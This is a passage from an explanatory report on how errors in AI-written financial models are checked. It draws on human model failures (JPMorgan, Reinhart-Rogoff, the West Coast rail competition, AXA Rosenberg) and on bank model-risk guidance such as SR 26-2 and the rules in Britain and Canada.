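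Workers' reports also suggest that AI still saves some time after checking is counted. According to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI 'brain fry' shows the hidden cost of workplace automation*, 85% of employees in a Workday survey said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, but they lost 40% of that time to correcting, rewriting and fact-checking. At that rate, someone who saved five hours would keep three.

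We can estimate how much checking would cancel out the time AI saves on financial models. Suppose a workbook takes ten hours to build by hand, and an AI system drafts it in almost no time. If 59% of drafts are accurate and a person rebuilds the rest from scratch, rebuilding takes 4.1 hours on average, so AI saves time if checking takes less than 5.9 hours. If checking takes 3.25 hours, the average for the Dartmouth audits, AI saves about 2.7 hours. On the hardest tasks, where 45% of drafts are accurate, the limit on checking falls to 4.5 hours.

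The press claim could well be right if the workbook also has to meet professional standards of layout and design and the owner rebuilds every draft that doesn't, because a 16% pass rate then leaves only 1.6 hours for checking. But few people would rebuild an accurate workbook because of its layout or design. More seriously, this calculation, like the GDPval one, assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad draft.

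AI may make no errors on simple, well-specified tasks. Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller AI systems, write 140 short briefs that each gave nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings. An automatic audit found no errors. If the briefs count as independent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.1% of such drafts contain an error, though many of them used the same filings, so the true limit is somewhat higher. Lijo assumed that a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. On those assumptions, checking is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong, so people could have skipped it for these briefs.

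For those briefs, the system only had to copy figures from the filings and calculate a profit margin. The factory owner's forecast also depends on things she may never have written down, such as which customers pay late and whether she plans to replace a machine next year. Even an AI system that copied 1,260 figures without a mistake could get these wrong.

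## What do recorded model failures show?

Tests and audits can measure how many errors a model contains, but they reveal little about how an error comes to affect a real decision. Investigations of failed models can show this. The four failures below left unusually detailed records. People wrote all four models, years before AI systems could have.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank's chief investment office measured risk with a model that calculated value-at-risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed only on rare bad days. If the one-day value-at-risk at the 95% level is $100 million, the portfolio should lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty.

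The bank switched to a new version of this model during the period of the losses, as the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* notes. A spreadsheet formula in the new version mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 4% to 6%, the change is 40% of the average but only 20% of the sum, so rates appeared to move half as much as they did. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports the bank's finding that the error lowered the value-at-risk.

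A risk committee had approved the new model. According to the magazine CFO, JPMorgan Chase's task force found that the investment office's risk committee met infrequently and that some risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge the office. The office's chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. The bank's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) acknowledges that scrutiny did not keep pace with the growing complexity of the trades. The bank reported the formula error in January 2013, after it investigated the losses.

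The $6.2 billion is the bank's total loss on the derivatives, not just the part caused by the formula error. The model only measured the risk of trades that people had chosen to make. A correct figure might have forced the traders to stop sooner, but they carried on despite other warnings. *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, from the investment website Insider Monkey, summarises the findings of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). According to this summary, another risk model indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, and a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". A different risk measure reached about 270% of its limit, and the head of the office agreed to raise the limit. The subcommittee's chairman told reporters that the traders had ignored limits and hidden losses, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013). Someone who raises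 one limit might well raise another, so we can't tell how much of the loss a correct model would have prevented.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's debt spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on government debt and economic growth. They used a spreadsheet to sort 20 advanced economies, year by year from 1946 to 2009, into four groups by debt as a share of annual output, and then averaged the growth rates in each group. Growth averaged about 3% to 4% a year in the three groups with debt below 90% of output, and −0.1% in the group with debt above 90%.

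Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth*, found that Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet formulas averaged rows 30 to 44 when the data ran to row 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This famous error explains only a small part of the result. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they gave each country in a group the same weight, however many years it had spent there. Someone also copied New Zealand's growth rate into the summary sheet as −7.9% instead of −7.6%. The table shows how each problem affected average growth in the high-debt group.

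| Problems included in the calculation | Average growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Wrong rows only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weights only | 1.9% |
| Wrong rows and missing years | 1.7% |
| Wrong rows and equal weights | 1.4% |
| Missing years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying error | −0.1% |

Most of the gap comes from the combined effect of missing years and equal weights on New Zealand's figures. The country's growth averaged 2.6% over its five years of high debt. Four of those years were missing, which left only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That single year counted for a seventh of the average, as much as Britain's 19 years of high debt. If Reinhart and Rogoff had corrected only the row numbers, they would still have found growth of about 0.3% or slightly less, and the paper's message would have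 been much the same.

Unlike the wrong rows, the weighting is a matter of judgement. Herndon and colleagues acknowledge that 19 years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence, so there could be a case for giving Britain less than 19 times the weight of New Zealand's one year. They object that Reinhart and Rogoff never made that case. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that they had used the wrong rows, but did not retract their main conclusions.

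The underlying data were online from the start, so other researchers could in principle have checked the paper, but the files did not show which years and methods Reinhart and Rogoff had used. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried repeatedly to reproduce the results and failed. His professor Robert Pollin at first assumed that Herndon must be wrong, as Pollin recalls in the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), but changed his mind after about a month. Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon their working spreadsheet in early April 2013. The critique came out eleven days later, when the error had been in print for about three years.

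Politicians in the US, Britain and the European Commission cited the paper in support of cutting public debt, and it was the only evidence on the economic effects of high debt in a budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed. But nobody can estimate how much money the error cost, because politicians who wanted spending cuts might have made them without the paper.

### The West Coast rail competition

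In 2012 Britain's Department for Transport ran a competition for the right to operate trains on the West Coast Main Line for at least 13 years. Bidders promised yearly payments to the government. To guard against the winner running out of money, the department could require the winner's parent company to commit to lending it money. The department told bidders it would use a model that simulated the franchise in 500 economic scenarios to set the size of the loan. It would increase the loan until the operator went bankrupt in no more than 22 of them (4.4%).

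Officials had originally built the model to work out how the yearly payments should vary with the state of the economy. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), by a team under the businessman Sam Laidlaw, identifies two main problems with its new use. One is that the model gave its answers in 2010 prices, but officials read them as amounts in later years' prices, which include inflation. This made the loans look nearly 50% smaller than they should have been. The two kinds of price are easy to confuse, and the inquiry's own list of findings swaps the terms for them.

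The other problem was that the model assumed a 1% fall in national output would reduce passenger revenue by about 1.4%, while the department's guidance to bidders used 1.8%. With 1.8% in the model, some of the loans would have needed to be two to three times as large as the department requested. With the requested loans, operators could have gone bankrupt in about 30% of scenarios instead of 4.4%. The lower figure came from a newer edition of the industry's forecasting handbook, so it wasn't obviously wrong, but the inquiry objected to the inconsistency between the model and the guidance. Two smaller mismatches between the model and the franchise contract made the loans slightly too large.

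A committee of senior officials at the department set the loans by its own judgement instead of using the model's figures. It lowered FirstGroup's loan to £190 million and raised Virgin's to £40 million. This was contrary to the published rules, and a flawless model would not have prevented it.

Officials told the inquiry that someone had reviewed the model internally, but there was no record of a model audit. The inquiry concluded that the department had too few staff for the work and prioritised finishing on time over quality. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) also found inadequate quality assurance and unclear responsibilities.

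The department announced in August that FirstGroup had won. One bidder asked the courts to review the process, and on 3 October the transport secretary cancelled the competition. He told Parliament that the department had discovered "unacceptable flaws" (Department for Transport, *Oral statement to Parliament*). The inquiry only covered events up to the August announcement, so it did not establish who discovered the flaws or how. Virgin kept running the trains for another two years (Forster, 2012, *DfT’s reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story*). A committee of MPs was still asking the department for a full breakdown of the costs (UK Parliament, *Cancellation of InterCity West Coast franchise competition report published*).

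### AXA Rosenberg's scaling error

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions such as pension funds and used a computer model to choose investments. One part of the model estimated which shares were good value, another estimated their risks, and a third, the optimiser, balanced the two and recommended a portfolio. In April 2007 the company introduced a new version of the risk part, and two programmers wrote the code to connect it to the optimiser.

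The optimiser received some risks as decimals and others as percentages, and the code failed to convert the decimals to percentages. For example, a 5% risk from owning too many oil companies, recorded as 0.05, would be treated as 0.05%, a hundredth of its true size. The optimiser therefore largely ignored risks that affect whole industries or countries. Unit errors in AI-written workbooks distort results in the same way.

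The company ran simulations before it introduced the new version, but they didn't reveal the error. Nobody independent checked the programmers' code, according to *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment firms. The company had told clients that an investment committee reviewed changes to the model, but this committee rarely met. When clients complained that their portfolios were too heavily exposed to certain industries, a symptom of the error, the company blamed market volatility.

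An employee found the error in June 2009, when he compared the existing risk model with a newer version and got unexpected results. He wanted to fix it immediately. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) describes how Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told the employee and the others who knew to keep quiet and wait for the next version. The firm corrected the model between September and November 2009 but didn't tell its clients until April 2010, two weeks after it told the SEC, which had just begun an examination.

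An outside consultancy estimated that the error had cost 608 of the company's 1,421 client portfolios a total of $217 million. The company repaid this sum and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and agreed to be barred from the industry. He and the company settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### What a recalculation would have caught

The table gives a rough judgement of which errors someone would have found by independently recalculating each result from the original data and a written description of the method.

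| Error | Would a recalculation have revealed it? | Question that could also have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan: divided by the sum | Yes | Why did measured risk fall when the model changed? |
| Reinhart and Rogoff: wrong rows | Yes | How many countries are in this average? |
| Reinhart and Rogoff: missing years and equal weights | Only if the description left them out | Should one year in New Zealand count as much as 19 in Britain? |
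| West Coast: 2010 prices | Probably not | Which year's pounds are these? |
| West Coast: revenue assumption | No | Why does the guidance use a different number? |
| AXA Rosenberg: unconverted decimals | Yes | Why do the portfolios hold so much of one industry? |

The question to ask at JPMorgan was especially easy because, according to Insider Monkey's summary, the new model cut the measured risk by 50% overnight. The formula error may not explain the whole fall, since other parts of the model may have changed too. But if measured risk suddenly halves, a reviewer should find out why before anyone relies on the model.

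According to detailed records, someone found each of the Reinhart–Rogoff and AXA Rosenberg errors by comparing two results that should have agreed. AXA Rosenberg's simulations were less useful, perhaps because nobody compared their results with a separate calculation. To catch this kind of error, the factory owner's accountant could calculate one month's closing balance by hand from the invoices and tax bills, without looking at the workbook's formulas.

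Recalculation is much less effective at catching the West Coast errors. A second analyst who followed the same method would have got the same loan figure in 2010 prices and might also have misread it. To catch the errors, someone had to ask whether a model built for one purpose suited another. Most of the wrong workbooks produced by the strongest AI systems resulted from misread instructions or poor judgement, which are more like the West Coast errors than like a wrong row number.

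### When people knew and nothing happened

Better checks would have done little good where managers ignored problems that people had already found. A few days after the West Coast committee set the loans, a partner at the department's outside law firm told the project leader that the rules required the loans to be set by a model, not by discretion. He replied that he thought the rules allowed discretion. She also raised the concern with the department's own lawyers, but the inquiry found no sign that any of them formally passed it on to their superiors. The papers sent to the minister described the 500 scenarios but did not explain that the committee had used its own judgement. An internal paper, probably from January 2012, had warned that if revenue followed the economy more closely than the model assumed, the loans might have to be too large for bidders to provide.

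The inquiry found that officials had given the minister inaccurate information, but made no finding about whether anyone had done so deliberately. Forster goes further, writing that officials hid concerns from ministers.

Deliberate concealment turned a programming mistake at AXA Rosenberg into a fraud case, but it may have caused only a small part of the clients' $217 million in losses. The error was in the model for about 26 months before anyone found it, and for another three to four months afterwards. If losses had built up evenly, only about $20 million to $30 million would have come after the discovery. The true split could be quite different, because the error lasted through the 2008 financial crisis. Still, an independent check of the code in April 2007 would probably have saved clients far more than prompt disclosure in June 2009.

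The documents support some common explanations for model failures only in particular cases:

- Time pressure is well documented for the West Coast competition, where the inquiry lists it among the causes.
- Dependence on one person is clearest at AXA Rosenberg. Only Rosenberg and a small group of trusted employees could see all of the code, and his authority kept them quiet. But he didn't make the error himself, and it was one of the employees working under him who found it.
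- A lack of replication mattered most for Reinhart and Rogoff, since outsiders found the error within days of getting the spreadsheet.

### The failures nobody hears about

All four cases became public because something unusual happened, such as a huge loss, a court challenge, a regulator's visit or a persistent graduate student. Nobody publishes a report about a wrong formula that an analyst finds and corrects the next day, and we never hear about errors that no one has found.

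The public record can make rare causes of model failure look common. Suppose 100 models fail and managers conceal the error in ten of them. Regulators are keen to prosecute concealment, so half of those ten become public, compared with 5% of the other 90. The public record would then contain five concealed failures and four or five ordinary ones. A reader would conclude that managers conceal errors in over half of all model failures, when the true share is 10%.

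The direction of an error also affects whether anyone finds it. JPMorgan's model understated risk, and the West Coast model understated the loans that bidders needed. People investigate when a loss is larger than a model predicted, but a model that overstates risk just makes its owner too cautious. If the factory owner's workbook leaves out the tax row, she runs short of cash and finds out why. She may never notice a missing customer payment, which would lead her to borrow too much and pay unnecessary interest.

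Failure records also lack a comparison group. AXA Rosenberg's code had no independent check, but neither did many models that never caused a scandal. The four cases can show how an error got past particular checks. To find out how much an independent check reduces the risk of failure, we would also need to know how often models fail with and without one.

### Fake footnotes and faulty formulas

The public record of AI mistakes is also likely to be lopsided. Lugo reports in *AI's hidden price tag* that Deloitte Australia refunded nearly AU$98,000, about 20% of the contract's value, because of AI-generated errors in a report for the government. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, counted 19 suspected fabrications in the 234-page report. It also found fake footnotes and invented claims in four PwC reports, and Lugo says similar investigations led EY and KPMG to retract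 reports.

The Deloitte case is about citations. Whether an AI system cites real sources doesn't show whether it will add up the right rows in a cash-flow forecast. The refund shows what the client got back for a defective report, but not whether anyone made a worse decision because of it.

Anyone can look up a footnote in a published report and see whether the source exists, but hardly anyone outside a company can open the workbook behind its budget. We should therefore expect to read about far more fake citations than wrong formulas, even if AI systems produced both equally often.

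An investigator who finds a faulty formula may not be able to tell who or what wrote it. As part of its settlement, AXA Rosenberg had to hire a consultant to review how it recorded errors and kept old versions of its code. A company that keeps similar records for its workbooks, including which parts an AI system wrote, could at least count its AI-written errors later.

### AI and losses at American banks

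Confidential records can avoid part of this problem. Large US banks must report their operational losses to the Federal Reserve. These are losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits, system failures and processing errors, rather than from bad loans. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) uses these reports to study 36 banks that together held about 82% of the industry's assets. The data contain 259,408 losses of at least $20,000 each, while two earlier researchers' databases, built from public information, contained about 7,300 and 2,426 events. The gap exists partly because small losses rarely make the news, but McLemore and Mihov also cite research showing that public sources omit substantial ones.

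One study measured a bank's investment in AI by the share of its employees whose online CVs showed AI skills. Banks with a share one standard deviation higher had 24% higher operational losses relative to their size. For the median bank, with $174 billion in assets, the difference is about $12 million a quarter.

Banks with more AI staff might differ from other banks in ways that also cause losses. McLemore and Mihov therefore looked at where the science and engineering graduates each bank employed in 2010 had studied. Banks with many graduates from universities strong in AI research could later hire AI specialists more easily. If these ties affect losses only by helping banks adopt AI, researchers can use them to separate AI's effect from the effects of other differences between banks. Losses were again higher at banks that had more AI staff because of these ties. The result held when they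 accounted for ties to universities strong in other areas of computer science, local job markets and the banks' losses before 2010.

This makes a causal effect more plausible but doesn't prove it. Banks that recruited from leading universities may also have run more complicated businesses, and the researchers could only partly measure that. With only 36 banks, a few unusual ones could strongly affect the result.

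The timing is also puzzling. Losses rose about a year after a bank increased its share of AI staff, and the effect then faded. McLemore and Mihov suggest that banks have problems with new systems at first and then learn to manage them. But if the effect fades, a bank with a high but steady share of AI staff shouldn't keep having higher losses. The gap between high-AI and low-AI banks would then have to come from banks that keep expanding their AI teams, or from another difference between the banks. Alternatively, the effect may last longer and the data may be too noisy to show it.

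Better risk management seems to help. Among the 17 banks for which the researchers had a measure of it, losses rose less with AI investment where risk managers were stronger and more independent. This fits the accounts of JPMorgan's investment office. However, the risk management data ended in 2013, and the researchers had to assume that the measure stayed the same until 2018.

The study is only indirect evidence about AI-written models. It covers 2010 to 2018, before banks could ask an AI system to build a workbook, and it counts AI specialists rather than AI-written work. The link to AI was clearest for fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and products, and system failures. For mistakes in processing and carrying out transactions, the estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant, so it could be zero or fairly large. None of these categories isolates faulty models.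 An error like AXA Rosenberg's might count as a problem with clients, and a wrong formula in a payments system as a processing mistake. Banks could also report only the losses they noticed.

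## How do banks validate models, and do their rules cover AI-written ones?

When the factory owner applies for a loan, her bank may use a model of its own to estimate how likely she is to repay. US bank regulators have published guidance on such models since at least 1997. The main check they recommend is validation, a structured assessment of whether a model is sound, performs as expected and suits its use.

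The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, in 2011. For fifteen years it was the standard text on model risk, the possibility of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

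### One credit model, from inventory to monitoring

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets has lent $200,000 to each of 10,000 small businesses, or $2 billion in total. Its credit model uses an applicant's income, debts, years in business and record of late payments to estimate the chance that the business will stop repaying, or default, within a year. The model predicts that 2% of current borrowers, or 200 businesses, will default. If the bank loses 40% of each loan that defaults, it can expect to lose $16 million a year.

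The bank lists this model in its inventory, with enough information to judge its risks. The inventory also helps the bank notice weaknesses that several models share. If its models for business loans, credit cards and mortgages all rely on the same unemployment forecast, one bad forecast can make all three wrong. The same could happen if one AI system wrote all three and made the same mistake each time.

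The bank then judges the model's materiality, or how much it matters. Under SR 26-2, this depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output affects the bank's business decisions. The bank can measure exposure in dollars, and here it is $2 billion. The purpose also counts as important, because the model helps the bank manage its financial risks. This model therefore needs thorough checks. For a model that forecasts visits to the bank's website, the bank might only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for more important uses.

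To assess the credit model's conceptual soundness, a validator asks whether its design makes sense, including why it uses those four inputs and whether the data behind it include a recession. She can also change the inputs and see how the estimate responds, as the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended in 2011. One more late payment could plausibly raise an applicant's estimated chance of default from 2% to 3%, but if it raises the estimate to 30%, the model is probably unstable. She might then compare the estimates with those of another model. Agreement is encouraging, but both models could contain the same mistake.

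Later she compares the estimates with what actually happened, which regulators call outcomes analysis. Suppose 300 borrowers default instead of the predicted 200. If each business defaulted or survived independently of the others, the standard deviation of the total would be

*√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14*

and a gap of 100 would be far too large to put down to chance. But a recession can push many businesses into default together, so the validator has to find out whether the model was wrong or the year was unusually bad.

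A correct total doesn't prove that the model works, either. Suppose it gives 5,000 borrowers a 1% chance of default and another 5,000 a 3% chance, so it predicts 50 defaults in the first group and 150 in the second. If 100 borrowers in each group default, the total matches the predicted 200, but the model has failed to tell safe borrowers from risky ones. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

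An AI system might write a credit model in an afternoon, but the bank still has to wait a year to compare the model's one-year forecasts with outcomes. For models that forecast far ahead, the 2011 guidance recommended early-warning measures in the meantime. For example, the bank could count how many new borrowers miss one of their first three payments.

Banks monitor a model for as long as they use it, because customers, products and the economy change. The Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted banks to track overrides, cases where staff overrule a model. If loan officers keep approving applicants the model rejects, and those borrowers repay as reliably as the rest, the model probably needs revising.

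None of these checks helps if the bank ignores the results. Regulators therefore recommend effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A statistician who reports to the head of small-business lending might find it awkward to argue that the model approves too many loans. The bank also can't rely on complaints from the model's users. The 2011 guidance warns that users are less likely to question results that benefit them. Loan officers whose pay depends on how much they lend would complain about good applicants the model rejects, but not about bad ones it approves.

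If a bank buys a model, the vendor might refuse to show it the code. Under SR 26-2, it is still sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, data and performance, and to evaluate any changes made to suit its business. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) calls this a demanding standard for community banks with little leverage over a major supplier, and suggests that pooling the work could help. CRA, a consultancy, sells help with validation, so it benefits if banks find the work hard.

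Validation normally comes before first use, but regulators allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. In that case, sound practice is to explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and to restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. For example, the bank could cap lending with the new model at $20 million until validation is complete. Banks may want to use these exceptions more often if AI systems write models much faster than people can validate them.

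### What changed in 2026

SR 11-7 already included most of these steps. The largest changes concern which methods count as models and what happens to banks that don't follow the guidance.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | A complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories |
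| Spreadsheets | "Particularly prone to model risk" | Simple arithmetic in them doesn't count as a model |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built the model nor use it | Rigour matters more than the bank's organisational structure |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |
| Banks that don't comply | No promise about criticism | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

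In *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the FDIC says that non-compliance with the guidance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk results in a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner couldn't criticise the bank in the example just because it had no inventory or skipped this year's review. She could probably object if the bank kept lending based on its credit model after learning that the model had missed a third of all defaults.

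CRA also argues that SR 26-2 defines model risk more narrowly, because the definition refers to "adverse financial consequences" and no longer mentions damage to a bank's reputation. But SR 26-2's introduction still lists flawed decisions and errors in financial reports among the possible results, so the change may make little practical difference.

Some of the relaxation came earlier for small banks. The OCC clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

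### Does the guidance cover AI-written models?

SR 26-2 has two exclusions that might apply. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces new text, code or images, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks in several steps. Claude is generative AI and can also work as an agent. SR 26-2's definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic, such as the sums in a spreadsheet, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

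The regulators don't discuss AI-written models, so we can only infer how their guidance applies. Their definition of a model depends on what it does, not on who or what wrote it. Suppose Claude writes a credit model as a program that fits a standard statistical formula to past loans. The finished program runs without Claude and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Since it applies statistical theory to data, SR 26-2 should cover it just as if a person had written it. The conclusion would be different if the bank sent each application to Claude and asked for the chance of default, because generative AI would then be making the estimate.

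The table applies the same reasoning to other cases.

| What the bank uses | Would SR 26-2 cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A statistical credit model that Claude wrote | Very probably | It applies statistical theory, whoever wrote it |
| Claude itself, estimating each applicant's chance of default | No | Generative AI makes the estimate |
| An AI agent that runs a statistical credit model and approves loans | The credit model probably, the agent no | The exclusion applies to the agent, not clearly to the model inside it |
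| An AI-written budget workbook that adds up rent and wages | No | It contains only simple arithmetic |
| An AI-written budget workbook that uses a statistical formula to predict deposits from interest rates | Probably, if it is complex enough | It applies economic and statistical theory |

Some cases will be hard to classify. CRA points out that AI agents often contain traditional models, which blurs the boundary between the two. The regulators also don't define "complex". If a budget workbook assumes that fee income will grow by 3% a year, multiplying by 1.03 is simple arithmetic, but someone had to choose the 3%. A bank could reasonably exclude the workbook and still have someone review the growth forecast.

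Being in a spreadsheet doesn't exempt a model from the guidance. JPMorgan's faulty value-at-risk calculation, for example, would count as a model today because it was based on statistical theory.

Even when the guidance clearly applies, validating an AI-written model may raise a new difficulty. Validators usually learn a lot from a model's developer, although they shouldn't rely on the developer alone. Even when a vendor's code is unavailable, the validator may have people to question. If Claude wrote the model, she can read all the code, but there is perhaps nobody who can explain why it uses those inputs or leaves out certain years. She can ask Claude, but the reason it gives may not be the actual one.

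A budget workbook that only adds up costs could go unvalidated, because SR 26-2 excludes both the workbook and the AI system that wrote it. Such workbooks can easily be wrong, since even a simple sum can refer to the wrong cell, a common error in the Dartmouth audit.

The exclusion is still defensible, because fully validating every workbook in a large bank would cost more than many of the errors it prevented. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators also expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. But each bank has to work out what controls an AI-written budget needs.

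### Should banks validate the AI system too?

Before SR 26-2 came out, banks disagreed about whether AI assistants needed validation. According to a Risk.net opinion piece, *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, most banks classified Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, as a productivity tool instead of a model, which let them give it to staff without the validation that SR 11-7 called for. At least two, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated such tools by default.

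Opponents of validating generative AI argue that it can't be done. Generative AI may answer the same question differently each time, and a head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net that nobody can validate a foundation model, the general-purpose system behind a product like Copilot. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, adds that vendors keep updating these systems and staff keep finding new uses for them. It calls traditional validation before deployment "nearly impossible" but argues that banks still have to manage the risks.

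Waiting for validation can also be risky. A bank that spends months validating an AI tool for finding security flaws may leave those flaws open to criminals who already use similar tools. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, has complained that outdated rules delay AI tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. The complaint could still be valid even though the institute's members would save money under lighter rules.

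Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, proposes that banks classify both a generative AI system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before use. He accepts that validation can't be exhaustive and would add other controls, including human review and a library of approved prompts. He says the proposal is based on testing, but he hasn't published the results because they're confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much validation helped.

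The objections are much stronger against validating a general-purpose system than against validating one use of it. A bank can't test every question staff might ask Copilot, but it can have Copilot summarise 500 past loan files and then count the errors in the summaries. If the answers vary, the bank can repeat each request several times and measure how often the answers are wrong. It would have to run the test again after an update, which is inconvenient but possible.

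Validating an AI-written model is easier than validating the AI that wrote it. The credit model that Claude wrote, for example, is a fixed program, so a validator can test it without validating Claude. Knowing how Claude performs on similar tasks would still help her judge how likely errors are and which kinds to look for.

Sharma considers human review the most important control against invented output. But Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, think it may matter more to keep someone accountable for the overall result. Reviewers in the spreadsheet experiments missed about 40% of the errors, which is some reason to doubt how well human review works.

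### The promised request for information

When the regulators published SR 26-2, they planned to issue a request for information, a formal invitation to comment, "in the near future". According to the OCC, it would cover model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. There was still no sign of the request by early December 2026. In November, the regulators extended a separate consultation on suppliers and other third parties, as announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). That consultation could affect how banks deal with AI vendors.

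Examiners have begun to look at AI anyway. By June they were asking banks about it during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, got their own set of questions and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). That same month, Harker argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already had some suitable tools.

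In November the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for generative and agentic AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI and doesn't describe how capable a system is. The OCC suggests that controls could depend on how much harm a failure would do rather than how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated system that only drafts documents inside the bank.

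That example could mislead a bank that uses AI to draft models. Claude may only draft the credit model, but an error in that draft could affect $2 billion of loans. To apply the OCC's reasoning consistently, the bank should judge the risk by how it uses the finished draft.

The OCC's framework fills only part of the gap that SR 26-2 left, and it creates no new requirements or expectations for banks. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), principles for managing model risk "may be instructive" for generative AI, and banks can adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks.

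### Wider definitions in Britain and Canada

Britain's rules, unlike the American ones, do not exclude generative AI. The Bank of England supervises banks through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), whose *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) apply to all models that inform business decisions, regardless of technology. That includes models that banks buy and models they use for financial reporting. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the remaining risk. Banks must also make a senior manager responsible for the overall system.

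The credit model Claude wrote would therefore count as a model in Britain too, and Claude itself probably would if it estimated each applicant's chance of default. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based calculations that affect important decisions, even if they don't count as models. A budget workbook that only adds up costs probably still wouldn't be covered, but a complicated one might be.

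However, these principles apply only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) clarified that firms don't have to meet the principles before they get this permission. They have 12 months to comply afterwards.

Canada's definition is even wider. Its financial regulator published the current version of Guideline E-23 in 2025, and the guideline takes effect in May 2027. According to CRA, it treats essentially any algorithm that processes data into an output as a model, including AI whose workings nobody can inspect. On that reading, Claude, the credit model and perhaps even the budget workbook would all be models. A wide definition needn't lead to heavy checking, because a bank can list a simple workbook and check it only briefly.

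A bank that operates in all three countries could easily end up with three different lists of models. CRA recommends keeping one inventory of every model and use of AI, recording the purpose of each and the people it affects. The bank would then use that inventory to work out which country's rules apply.

The British government has its own guidance for analysts, the Aqua Book. HM Treasury published it in 2015, after the failed rail competition led to a review of government models. It covers analysis in general, so it applies to a workbook even if there is no particular theory behind it. The Aqua Book separates verification, which tests whether a model is free of errors and meets its specification, from validation, which tests whether it is right for the decision. It also sets out different roles for commissioning the analysis, carrying it out and assuring its quality, and recommends more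 checking for more important decisions.

An AI-written budget would fit into this system without a new definition. The AI would do part of the analyst's work, and other people would still specify the question and check the answer. The distinction between verification and validation is also useful, because an accountant who traces every formula has done only part of the verification.

### Is validation worth the cost?

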